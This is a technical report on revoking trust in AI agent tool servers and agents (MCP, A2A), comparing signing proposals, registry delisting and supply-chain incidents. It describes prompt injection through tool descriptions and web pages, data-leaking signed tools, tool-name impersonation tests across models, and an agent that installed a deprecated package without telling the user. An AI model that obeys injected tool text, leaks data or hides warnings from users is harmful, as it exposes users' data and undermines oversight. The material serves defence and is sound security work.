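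The host's log is some help with the investigation. It records the level and the signer's key for each connection that passes the checks, so the company can search for connections that relied on the stolen key. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which exposes later edits. Metere warns that the hashes don't reveal the deletion of the newest entries and advises companies to send copies to another system. Even a complete log doesn't show what the thief has signed that the hosts haven't accepted.

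Recovery would be much faster if the lock let a running host accept signed instructions to remove a signer, but not to add one. An attacker who abused this could cut the agent off from its tools but couldn't get a hostile server approved. Browser makers' block lists already work this way.

### The case for a small root that nobody can change

The best argument for this design is that each company chooses its own signers. The break-in at DigiNotar endangered users in Iran because browsers around the world trusted its root. If a thief steals the key of a signer that only one company trusts, only that company's hosts are at risk. The company can also remove the signer without waiting for a browser maker to weigh the interests of millions of other users. A company with ten hosts and a script to restart them could do this in less time than Chrome took to block eMudhra.

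Locking the trust root at startup also prevents an attack that is probably easier than stealing a key. Agents read text from strangers, and some can run code on the machine they work on. If a hostile email could lead an agent to add a signer, the eight checks would offer little protection. For a company with a few hosts that it can restart quickly, slower key removal is a reasonable tradeoff for preventing this attack. The company should protect the list of servers just as carefully. Metere promises that nothing can change the trust root after startup but doesn't promise the same for that list, even though it keeps out new servers signed with a stolen key.

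The argument gets weaker as more companies share a signer. Metere wants MCP to adopt the design so that any host can check the same file, but the file holds only one signature, so a server with customers at fifty companies can't publish an approval from each company's own signer. The companies would need to trust a common signer. If its key leaked, all fifty would have to learn of the leak, edit their lists and restart their hosts, and the design provides no way to notify them.

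They would be in much the same position as the operators of Go programs after the eMudhra compromise. They also wouldn't have a public log like CT to search for the thief's approvals, although Metere allows others to build one into their versions. Judged by the web's record, the design is sound within one company but isn't ready to be a shared standard.

### Proposal 2809 and the missing expiry date

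Metere's proposal to add the design to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is number 2809. MCP's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, listed it as a draft, and it wasn't among the accepted or final proposals in the project's index on 28 October. Under the project's rules, a proposal needs a sponsor, normally a working group, and the maintainers close any proposal that goes 180 days without one. Metere's paper, dated 2 June, already cites the number, so without a sponsor the proposal would have reached that limit by 29 November. The author can revive a closed proposal by finding a sponsor.

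The proposal lets a server deliver its assertion either as a file or in the reply to the opening handshake of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's July revision removed that handshake, so only delivery as a file still works. The MCP project's security group still considers signed approvals and trust roots within the protocol's scope, but the July revision contains no form of server approval.

Metere leaves two protections to future work, short lifetimes for assertions and an online service, modelled on OCSP, for revoking signers' keys. Short lifetimes would make old approvals expire but wouldn't stop a thief who has the signer's key. Revoking the key would stop the thief, though a list that the company sends to its hosts would suit this design better than live queries like OCSP's.

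Adding an expiry date will get harder with time. Under the proposed rules, a host ignores any field that version 1 doesn't define, so an expiry date added to a version 1 file would have no effect. A host also rejects any file with a version number it doesn't know, so a version 2 file would fail on every host that hasn't been updated. Must-Staple ran into a similar problem on the web, where millions of browsers and servers were already in use. Few public tool servers publish these files so far, so introducing a new version before wider adoption would break little.

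## Agent certificate proposals that include revocation

Metere leaves revocation to future work, but other proposals address it. Sharif's MCPS, the signing layer for MCP, has signed revocation lists and a rule for hosts that can't get a list. Maloyan and Namiot set deadlines for revoking a tool server's certificate. Two other designs, one for signing tool definitions and one for agents that call each other, mention revoked keys but barely explain how a host would find out about them. None of these four proposals is part of MCP.

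### Passports and trust levels in MCPS

MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The latest version is dated 21 August 2026 and expires on 22 February 2027. Sharif submitted it as an individual, without IETF endorsement, so the intended status on its first page, "Standards Track", is only the author's aim. Under the IETF's standard notice, such drafts may be cited only as work in progress.

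Each host and tool server in MCPS has a passport, a signed statement that binds a public key to a name and a web address. A trust authority, which plays the part of a CA, signs the passport. The holder signs every message with its own key. Unlike Metere's assertions, a passport contains the server's public key and an expiry date. How much a host checks depends on the trust level:

- L0 has no checks. A passport that a server signs for itself counts as L0.
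- L1 requires a passport from any authority.
- L2 requires one from an authority in the host's trust root.
- L3 adds signed tool definitions, and the authority must have confirmed that the server controls its address.
- L4 adds a security audit by the authority, authentication in both directions and revocation checks.

Revocation checks are therefore compulsory only at L4, and hosts skip them by default at L1 to L3. Sharif's sample host passport is at L2 and lasts 184 days, from 1 March to 1 September. If a server has a similar passport and a thief copies its key on the first day, hosts with default settings will accept the thief until September, even if the authority revokes the passport the same day.

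L4 is much faster. Hosts download the authority's revocation list every 300 seconds by default, so they should reject a revoked passport within about five minutes after it appears on the list. They can also check the status of a single passport. In both cases, the host must get the address from the authority or from its own settings, never from the server it is checking. Otherwise a thief could direct the host to a server that always returns "active".

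The list has one avoidable weakness. It shows when the authority last changed it, but not when the next one is due. If the authority has revoked nothing for a month, a month-old list is still current, and a host can't distinguish it from an old copy that an attacker is replaying to hide a recent revocation. The web's revocation lists include a due date for this reason. (An attacker would normally have to get past TLS as well.)

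### When the authority is offline

An L4 host that can't reach the authority must refuse the passport once its stored answer is too old. The same rule applies at lower levels if the operator has turned on revocation checks. Sharif tells operators who would rather fail open to turn the checks off. This is more honest than what browsers did, because the operator knows there is no check.

A stored answer lasts only 300 seconds by default, so an outage of more than five minutes stops every L4 call that depends on that authority. Outages of OCSP responders typically lasted hours. Operators can store answers for longer, but this also keeps revoked servers working for longer. After one bad outage, many operators would probably move down to L3, where the default is not to check.

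Sharif advises hosts to try each authority that could have issued the passport, but a second authority doesn't help much because a host may accept a status answer only if the issuing authority signed it.

### A stolen authority key

Sharif calls the compromise of a trust authority "catastrophic" and compares it to that of a certificate authority. The draft's remedies are hardware protection for the key, rotation procedures, prompt revocation lists, pinning and several authorities instead of one.

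Revocation lists offer little protection if a thief has the authority's signing key. The authority signs the lists with the same key that signs passports, so the thief can sign an empty list. The lists also identify passports by number, and the authority doesn't know the numbers on the thief's forgeries. A query about a forged passport might return "unknown" if it reaches the real authority, but Sharif doesn't say that hosts must refuse such a passport. Accepting only passports reported as "active" would close this gap. DigiNotar's status server had much the same gap until the company changed its rule.

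A host that trusts several authorities can more easily drop one after its key is stolen, but the chance that at least one key is stolen is also higher. A passport has room for one signature, so any authority in the host's trust root can vouch for a server alone. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each authority's key, a host that trusts three authorities has a 1 − 0.95³ chance, or about 14%, of trusting a stolen key. Requiring two signatures would reduce the risk but would require a change to the passport format.

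Replacing the authority's key raises the problem that Smashing Magazine had. Sharif recommends that hosts pin the key but doesn't mention a spare. A host that has pinned the old key will reject the genuine replacement, while a host that instead fetches the key from a web address will accept whatever key a domain hijacker puts there. The authority needs to distribute a spare key before it has to replace the current one.

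Recovering from the theft of a server's key is simpler. The server's operator generates a new key and requests a passport that includes a hash of the old public key, so the authority knows which passports to revoke. Anyone can compute that hash, and the thief can sign with the old private key, so neither proves that the request came from the operator. The authority should therefore confirm control of the server's address again, preferably through a channel the thief can't use. Sharif also recommends a grace period in which hosts accept both passports. That suits a planned key change, but after a theft it only gives the thief more time to use the old one.

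### MCPS and the July version of MCP

In Sharif's August draft of MCPS, the host and server negotiate trust levels and exchange passports during MCP's opening handshake. The draft's examples use the March 2025 version of MCP, but MCP's July revision removed that handshake. As written, MCPS doesn't yet work for a host and server that use only the current protocol, because they would need another way to exchange passports.

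The protocol has reference code for Node.js (75 tests) and Python (53 tests). Sharif has a patent pending on the protocol, which may make other companies hesitate to adopt it.

### Four hours to revoke and one to find out

Maloyan and Namiot's design, AttestMCP, gives each tool server a certificate that lists the kinds of MCP function the server may offer. They considered one central authority and a web of trust, in which users vouch for each other's keys, but chose a federation. Makers of host software, such as Anthropic and JetBrains, would each run a certificate authority and cross-sign the others' keys.

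The vendors would keep shared revocation lists. They would revoke a certificate within 4 hours in an emergency, such as a hijacked package account, and within 24 hours otherwise. Servers would staple a status answer to their certificates and refresh it every hour. In the worst case, the CA takes all the time it has and the host has just received a "good" answer:

emergency: 4 + 1 = 5 hours

standard: 24 + 1 = 25 hours

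Both totals leave out the time before anyone notices the theft. They also assume that a status answer expires after an hour, but Maloyan and Namiot say only how often the server refreshes it. A thief who is posing as the server won't refresh anything and will replay the last "good" answer for as long as it is valid. If answers last a week, as OCSP answers typically did, the emergency figure rises from 5 hours to 7 days and 4 hours. The thief could also leave the answer out, and AttestMCP has no rule for that case. (Maloyan and Namiot cite Let's Encrypt as a model, although it had shut down its OCSP service five months before their paper.)

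The sample certificate has no serial number, so a revocation list would have to identify it some other way, perhaps by its hash. It also has no public key. The server authenticates its messages with a secret that it shares with the host, and the paper doesn't explain how the two agree on that secret. Without a link between the certificate and a key, a host can't distinguish the certificate's owner from someone who has copied it.

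Maloyan and Namiot tested a version of AttestMCP that runs on the host. Across 847 attack scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The scenarios covered hostile instructions and data passed between servers, but not stolen or revoked certificates, so the tests did not evaluate revocation.

### Who would enforce the deadlines

AttestMCP's deadlines are service-level agreements, which are normally promises in a contract, but Maloyan and Namiot don't name anyone who would measure a CA's response or penalise a late one. They also don't say when the four hours begin. eMudhra, a commercial CA that the browser makers supervised, would have missed the emergency deadline by hours even counting from when it acknowledged the report of its weak keys. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that their deadlines would burden an ecosystem that relies on volunteers.

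On the web, browser makers can enforce the rules because they can remove a CA. In AttestMCP, the companies with that power would also run the CAs. If Anthropic's CA repeatedly responded late, JetBrains could withdraw its cross-signature, but that would cut JetBrains customers off from every server that Anthropic had certified. Anthropic would have to decide whether to remove its own CA from its products. An outside body could publish each CA's response times, which would at least make delays visible.

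### ETDI and the user's approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which signs tool definitions instead of certifying servers. A tool's provider signs the tool's name, description, schema, version number and permissions. The host checks the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores a hash of the approved definition. It asks for approval again if the content or version changes, which would expose a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

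Bhatt and colleagues' scheme offers little protection if someone steals the provider's key. A thief could rewrite the description of `get_weather` and sign it as a new version. The signature would be valid, so the host would ask the user to approve an update, and the user would have no reason to refuse. The published checking procedure has no revocation step. The provider's public key may come with the host software, from a key registry or through a CA, but Bhatt and colleagues don't say how a host would learn that the provider had withdrawn the key.

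A second version of ETDI uses OAuth. An identity provider issues a signed token for each version of a tool, and Bhatt and colleagues note that such providers can revoke tokens. Revocation stops the thief from getting new tokens, but a host can validate an existing one with the provider's public key, without contacting the provider. Bhatt and colleagues recommend storing those keys to save time. A host that does so accepts a revoked token until it expires, and they don't say how long tokens should last. They list key management among the challenges. They have also published demonstration code.

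### Signed agent cards

An agent can also pass work to another company's agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). For the host, this is much like calling a remote tool. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing its address, skills and login requirements. A2A is the most widely backed of the four designs, with support from more than 150 organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates to March, includes signed cards. The official Python and JavaScript software kits can sign and verify them.

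The card's signature is optional. It names the signing key and may include a web address for downloading the matching public key. This address weakens the check, because an intruder who controls the agent's website can replace the card, sign it with a new key and put the matching public key at the address in the card. A client that uses the downloaded key without further checks will accept the replacement. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties even a genuine card to the software that is running.

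A2A forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys but doesn't specify where they can find out that a key has been revoked, so individual programs handle this in their own ways. Bernstein, which serves signed cards, keeps an old key on its website for 24 hours after a change, and clients accept the key until their stored copy of the key list expires. A client that stores the list for an hour can therefore accept the old key for up to 25 hours after the change. If a key is stolen, the operator should remove it immediately.

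A card can also have several signatures. According to AG2's *Card signing* documentation, the verifier in AG2, a framework for building agents, accepts a card if any one of them is valid. During a planned key change, the operator can sign with both the old and new keys so that no client loses access. This doesn't retire a stolen key, because the thief can sign a card with that key alone, so each client has to stop accepting the key.

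Red Hat's *sigstore-a2a*, a technology preview, signs agent cards through Sigstore, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Clients would still need a list of bad cards to reject, as they do for software signed with Sigstore.

### The four designs compared

| | MCPS | AttestMCP | ETDI | Signed agent cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the root | Any organisation; each host chooses which to trust | Makers of host software, who cross-sign | Provider keys from the host's maker, a registry or a CA; or an identity provider | Each client decides which keys to trust |
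| What is signed | Passports, messages and tool definitions | Server certificates | Tool definitions | The agent card |
| Lifetime | Set by the authority; about six months in the example | 365 days in the example | Not specified | No expiry date required |
| How revocation travels | Signed list or status query | Shared lists and stapled answers | Through the identity provider, in the OAuth version only | Not specified |
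| If status is unavailable | Refuse at L4; no check by default at L1 to L3 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| How the root is replaced | New key at a web address or in each host's settings | Not specified | Not specified | Each client changes its own keys |
| Implementation | Reference code | Test version on the host | Demonstration code | Official Python and JavaScript kits |

Only MCPS has a rule for missing revocation status information. By default, hosts at most of its trust levels do not check revocation status, so the outcome is the same as with a browser that fails open.

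### How a revoked server can avoid the check

All four designs let hosts work with servers or agents that have no signature, because almost none had one when the designers began. This makes revocation easy to evade, because after an authority revokes a hostile tool server's certificate, the server can stop presenting it and pass as an older server that never had one.

AttestMCP would start in a permissive mode that accepts unsigned servers with a warning. If a host has a record of an earlier certificate from the server, it shows a security warning, but a new host shows only the ordinary warning for unsigned servers. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in permissive mode if most servers remain unsigned, which they say would cancel the security benefits. MCPS treats an unsigned server as L0, so the host connects unless its operator has set a higher minimum. ETDI lets the host choose whether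 to hide, block or warn about unsigned tools. A2A recommends that clients verify signatures but doesn't require it.

A website can't do this, because a browser won't accept a site at an HTTPS address without a certificate. A company that wants revocation to work should therefore refuse unsigned servers from the start, at least for tools that can move money or read private files. It could keep a list of exceptions for the few unsigned servers it still needs.

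### One shared authority, a federation or local roots

The designers also disagree about who should approve servers. The argument for one shared authority is simplicity. The operator of a small server needs only one approval, which every host accepts, and knows whom to contact when the server's key leaks. Hosts need only one revocation list, and one public log can show everything the authority has signed. A specialist organisation can also afford secure hardware and staff on call at weekends.

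*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of agent certificates under a root CA. Each certificate contains a hash of all the tools an agent may use, so an agent that gains a tool loses its access until someone approves the change. Revocation is the last of four checks. But Zhou assumes that an attacker can't compromise the CA, and a shared authority does worst when that happens. Removing Symantec was slow even though its customers could move to other CAs. With only one authority, server operators would have no other CA to move to. Host makers would have to keep trusting a compromised authority or cut off every signed tool, and they would probably keep trusting it for as long as they could.

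A federation gives server operators an organization to contact. Its members would also make the hosts, so they could distribute a block themselves, as Google did for Chrome after the eMudhra report.

Cross-signing undermines much of this. Maloyan and Namiot list federation as a mitigation for CA compromise, but if every vendor accepts every other vendor's certificates, a thief needs only the worst-protected key to reach all their users. Five vendors that all cross-sign each other create 20 cross-certificates. To remove one CA, each of the other four vendors must withdraw its cross-signature or block the CA's key, and the fifth must act against its own CA. Users stay exposed until the slowest vendor acts. After the eMudhra report, browser and operating system makers finished days apart. Vendors could limit which servers each cross-signature covers, but Maloyan and Namiot don't propose this.

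With local roots, each company approves servers for its own hosts. *A2A Trust* (2026), another individual IETF draft and not a standard, describes an organisation whose own CA signs templates for its agents and keeps the revocation list. MCPS also lets any organisation run its own authority, even on a network with no internet connection. As in Metere's design, a stolen authority key then endangers only one company, which can distrust the key without having to consider anyone else's interests.

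The drawback is that companies are slow to learn of a leaked key. The weather server's operator may not know which companies have approved the server, so it can't warn them all when the key leaks. Small companies may also have nobody watching for reports, so a firm with five developers might not act on a Saturday report until Monday.

The web's record favours using local roots for approvals and a shared list of stolen keys. An attacker who takes over a shared approval service can get a hostile server admitted everywhere, but one who takes over the list can only stop tools from working or hide new thefts. Companies could override an entry for a server they can't do without. The list should identify keys rather than certificates, as Chrome's block did. Somebody would have to pay for the list and staff it at weekends, and the makers of host software are the obvious candidates because they already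 send their users updates.

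## Tool registries, package pins and validly signed malicious updates

A shared list of stolen keys can't protect users from a publisher who releases a malicious update, because nobody has stolen the publisher's key. In September 2025 an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, added one line of code that secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. Docker (2025), which runs a catalogue of tool servers, described the package as an impersonation. It used the name of Postmark, an email-delivery service, but Postmark hadn't published it.

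### Whether a signature would have stopped postmark-mcp

Whether the host would have accepted the update depends on whose signature it required. A host that had pinned the publisher's key at the first installation would have accepted it, because the same publisher would have signed it. Sigstore would have made no difference, since it shows which account released a package and the account hadn't changed.

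A rule that only Postmark may sign a server for Postmark would have blocked the package even before it contained anything harmful. But hosts can't apply that rule everywhere, because outsiders write many legitimate servers for well-known services.

Requiring an independent reviewer to sign each version would have given somebody a reason to look at the update. A reviewer can easily spot an extra recipient on every email by comparing the two versions line by line, but will miss it if they sign routine updates without reading them.

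### Names and logins in the official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 and is still in preview. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry gives a server's name, its description and where to get it, such as an npm package or a web address. The registry does not hold the code itself. The project expects hosts to use marketplaces and other catalogues, which copy the entries and may add their own checks.

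Publishers can only use names tied to a GitHub account or domain they can prove they control. The GitHub user alice can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and whoever controls example.com can publish names beginning with `com.example`. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Previously, any member could do so and could have overwritten the organisation's servers. Under these rules, postmark-mcp's author would have had to list it under a personal name instead of Postmark's domain, which might have warned a careful user.

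To publish under a domain, the publisher puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then logs in to the registry by signing a timestamp with the private key. If someone steals the private key, the publisher has to delete the old record as well as add a new one. According to the Model Context Protocol, the registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's DNS records, so a stolen key keeps working as long as its record remains.

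One advantage of keeping the key in DNS is that a domain hijacker's key stops working when the owner restores the records, but anything the hijacker has already published stays in the registry.

The registry also checks that a package belongs to the server entry that names it. An npm package must contain the server's name in its metadata, and a Python package must have it in its description. This stops a stranger from listing someone else's package, but it doesn't show that the code is safe or unchanged. The rules are stricter for MCPB bundles, a packaged format for local servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, their entries must include a hash of the file, which the host checks before installation. An intruder who swaps the file therefore also needs the registry login to publish a new version with the new file's hash.

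The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the catalogues that copy its entries. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

### What Docker builds and reviews

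Docker's catalogue has more than 300 servers, some of which run in containers on the user's machine and others on the provider's. Docker builds and signs all the local ones. It builds each from a specific commit hash, which always identifies the same source code, unlike a branch name or tag, which can later point to different code.

Every night a program looks for new commits and proposes updates. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, review the changes, and a critical finding blocks the update. Hostile code could contain instructions aimed at these reviewers, so Docker runs the agents without access to the internet, passwords or keys. As of December 2025, the agents had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. People still made the final decision, though Docker hoped eventually to approve most updates automatically. A change as small as the one in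 postmark-mcp would then get through if the AI reviewers missed it.

Docker's signature shows that Docker built the software from a particular commit. It isn't the original publisher's signature, and the catalogue marks that publisher only as a "known publisher" or a member of the community. Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* say that users can have Docker's gateway verify signatures by starting it with an extra option, and describe the company's security measures as "best-effort".

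Docker's example of a manual check downloads the public key from a GitHub repository each time, so an intruder who controlled the repository could substitute another key. A company that relies on this check should store its own copy of the key.

### What delisting leaves on the machine

When the official registry opened, the Model Context Protocol (2025) said that maintainers could remove bad entries "from public access". In practice, they set an entry's status to "deleted", which usually leaves its metadata readable. Since February 2026, publishers have been able to change the status of one or all versions themselves, according to the registry's code history on GitCode. Someone who stole a publisher's login could presumably use the same feature to delist the legitimate versions.

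Catalogues fetch changes from the MCP Registry about once an hour. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says they "may prefer" to remove deleted servers, but doesn't require it. The package itself stays on npm or PyPI until that package registry removes it, so the Model Context Protocol project asks users to report malicious servers there first.

Suppose a user installs a hostile version of the weather server on Monday and the registry deletes the entry at 10:00 on Tuesday. By about 11:00, most catalogues have stopped offering it to new users. The user who installed it on Monday still has the package, and the host starts it from a local settings file without checking any registry, so delisting alone never ends that user's exposure.

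Docker's catalogue has the same limit. Local servers keep working offline once a user has downloaded them, and the user's copy of the catalogue may be out of date. Docker's *Use MCP Toolkit from the CLI* lists separate commands for removing a server from a catalogue and from a user's profile, the set of servers the user's agents can call. Removing a server stops its container but leaves the software and any stored credentials on the machine. After removing a malicious email server, the user should also revoke its credentials with the email provider, since the attacker may have copied them.

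A company can cover some of this gap with an hourly script. The registry's interface can filter for entries that have changed since a given time, so the script can check new deletions against an inventory of installed servers and block any matches. The company has to keep that inventory, and the script needs an alarm for failed updates because the registry doesn't guarantee uptime.

### Stolen publishing credentials

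Someone who steals an honest publisher's release credentials can also issue malicious updates. Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal developers' publishing credentials and use them to release infected versions of the developers' packages. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a variant on PyPI hit packages with MCP-related names and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants.

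Recovery is easier after credentials are stolen than it was with postmark-mcp. The real owner can revoke the credentials, withdraw the thief's versions and release a clean one, and users can keep using versions from before the theft. When the publisher is malicious, no honest owner can do this, and users have little reason to trust the earlier versions either.

A package registry may remove a hijacked release within minutes or hours of its publication. A host that waits three days before installing any new version would therefore avoid many hijacked releases, but it would also get security fixes three days late.

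### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

Delaying updates requires control over what the host installs, and pinning a version gives less control than it seems to. Researchers at Corelight, a network-security company, examined a tool server they had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages it needs. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

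The cause was uvx, a program that downloads and starts Python packages. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx didn't use it. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions the package's looser requirements allowed. The cache contained 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

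Suppose a hijacked dependency is available for three hours, and a workstation rebuilds its environment once every 48 hours at a random time. The chance that the workstation fetches the bad version is 3/48, or about 6%. For a company with 100 such workstations, the chance that at least one fetches it is 1 − (45/48)^100, or about 99.8%.

A signature on the server's own package wouldn't reveal a changed dependency, because the package itself hasn't changed. Any code in a dependency runs with the server's access, which can be broad. On Corelight's machines, tool servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week.

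Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to one badly configured server.

The researchers then froze five servers by installing each once from a lock file and starting it directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, no dependency changed. But 40 packages in one frozen server were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. A frozen server that installed a hijacked version will also keep it until somebody intervenes, whereas a server that keeps rebuilding will probably drop it once PyPI removes it. A company that freezes its servers therefore needs someone to check the locked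 versions against new security warnings.

### Abandoned servers that agents remember

Coding agents sometimes choose and install tool servers themselves. Glow Labs, a security research group, studied real sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its developers had abandoned. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The researchers called the pattern MCPhantom and found it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

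Glow Labs looked only at sessions where agents had chosen abandoned servers, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often they do so. The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, which is a better sign of scale, though agents won't account for all of them.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst, in a server that controls a web browser, lets hostile text on a web page lead the agent to run any command on the machine. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that used it. The maintainers had archived the server in May 2025 and said they wouldn't fix the flaw, though they would consider marking the package as deprecated.

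That warning may not help. In one session the agent looked up a package and received the message "This package is deprecated", but installed it without telling the user. Delisting may not help either, because an agent that remembers a package's name can install it straight from npm. The host has to refuse the package, preferably by allowing agents to install only servers from an approved list. Refusal also protects against an attacker who steals an abandoned package's publishing credentials. Those credentials would be useful to an attacker because agents still install the package and its developers no longer watch it.

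### Signed tools that leak

Even a fully pinned and signed server can contain hidden code from the start. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues tested this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) by building a tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool did its job and had a valid signature from a publisher whose key the host had pinned, but it also kept confidential items from earlier calls and added them to later requests. With only signature and pin checks, it leaked data in all three trials.

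They also tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which internet addresses a tool may contact. It blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address, but the scanning tool still leaked data by sending it to a permitted address. Across 91 variants of hostile tools, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. The second method helps an attacker only if they can read what arrives at the permitted address, for example because they run the service.

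Aun and colleagues propose running each call in temporary copies of the tool that receive only the data the destination may see. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, whereas the other defences leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. They wrote both the attacks and the defence, so someone else should repeat the test. The defence also doesn't stop a tool from sending harmful commands to a service it may use. It would still be useful alongside revocation, because it limits what a hostile tool can leak before anyone notices it.

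### Changed definitions and borrowed names

An update can also change what a user's earlier approval covers. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an option for the agent to choose which shell interprets a command. A rule that blocks a harmful action in one shell may not block it in another. A compatibility check would not have caught this problem, because old calls still worked.

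*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to tools' inputs. Of these, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of the 580 also let the tool accept something new. At least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Most of those came from a few servers, so the figures don't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

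The study also covered eight hosts, software kits and scanners. Of the six whose behaviour could be determined, none asked for approval again when a tool's inputs widened. Asking after every change to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests over the 21 months studied. The study's own rule, which asks only when the inputs widen or the effect is unclear, would have produced 645. Neither approach detects a server that changes its behaviour without changing the tool's definition.

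A host also has to repeat its checks while it runs. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) tested a program that hashes approved interface descriptions only at startup. When Gupta edited one of the description files afterwards, the program didn't detect the change until it restarted.

Tool names cause a different problem because two servers can use the same one. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five models to an honest server and a hostile one, then requested a task that the honest server offered. They tested 12 versions of the hostile tool 50 times each per model. When the hostile tool copied only the name, no model chose it more than once. When it also copied the description and accepted the same inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it all 50 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 42 times. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it three times and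 otherwise asked the user.

The two tools were nearly identical in that test, so a model choosing at random would have picked the legitimate one about half the time. The 50 out of 50 results therefore probably reflect something else, such as the order in which the host listed the tools. Even so, a host can't rely on the model to distinguish tools by who provides them. If the host blocks a hostile server only by its address, the attacker can offer the same tool from another address, and the model may choose it again.

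### What a revocation has to name

These cases need different kinds of revocation. If a notice names the wrong thing, harmful code keeps running or honest tools stop.

| What has happened | What to revoke | Why something else would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher turns malicious | The publisher's identity and all its keys | The publisher can replace a blocked version with a new one |
| A thief steals publishing credentials | The credentials and every version released with them since the theft | Cancelling the credentials leaves the bad versions installed |
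| An attacker hijacks a dependency | The dependency's name, version and hash | Blocking one server misses the others that use the dependency |
| Developers abandon a server with a serious flaw | Every affected version of the package | There is no fixed version to move to |
| A signed release contains hidden code | That release's hash, and the publisher's key if the publisher is responsible | The tool definition may look harmless |
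| A tool definition changes in a harmful way | The definition's hash together with the server's identity | Another provider may use the same tool name |

A host can act on these notices only if it knows what it is running. For each server, it should record the publisher, version, package hash, full list of dependencies and hash of each tool definition. Docker's images come with a signed list of their components, which makes this easier for local servers. The host can't see a remote server's code or dependencies, so the server's operator has to check for a hijacked dependency and tell customers. Until then, the host can only block the whole server.

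The first report of a malicious update often won't show whether the publisher or someone who stole its signing key released it. For tools that handle money or private files, the safer first step is to block everything from that publisher. If an investigation then finds that the key was stolen, the company can restore the versions released before the theft.

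## Measuring whether a revocation reached every tool gateway

Blocking a publisher protects a company only once every machine that enforces the block has applied it. A company may route its agents' calls through several gateways, each of which stores a copy of the agents' permissions to avoid checking a central server on every call. When the company withdraws a permission, every copy has to change. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured what happens when some copies don't change even though the revocation message appears to have arrived. They withdrew an agent's permission to use tools, which is easier than withdrawing a signer's key.

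### Six stages, from decision to effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages. In the table's example, at 10:00 a company withdraws an agent's permission to write to its customer database.

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The company's identity server marks the permission as withdrawn |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message | The identity server saves the message for delivery |
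| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver replies "202 Accepted" |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the message | The message is on the receiver's disk |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored a refusal and sent a receipt | All eight gateways report that they now refuse the agent's calls |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred in a set period | The agent has added no rows to the database by 10:10 |

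The revocation counts as complete only if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every listed gateway. C1 to C3 help an operator locate a fault but don't show that anything has stopped.

An acknowledgement of a revocation message is weak evidence that any gateway has applied it. *RFC 8935* (Backman, Jones and colleagues), the standard for delivering such messages, advises the receiver to reply as soon as it has checked and stored a message, and to do any further work afterwards. This keeps the sender from waiting, but the reply normally comes before any gateway has changed. The standard also lets receivers ignore messages that aren't relevant to them.

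### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

The main experiment used 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and the others ran the identity server Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls and a program that caused the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

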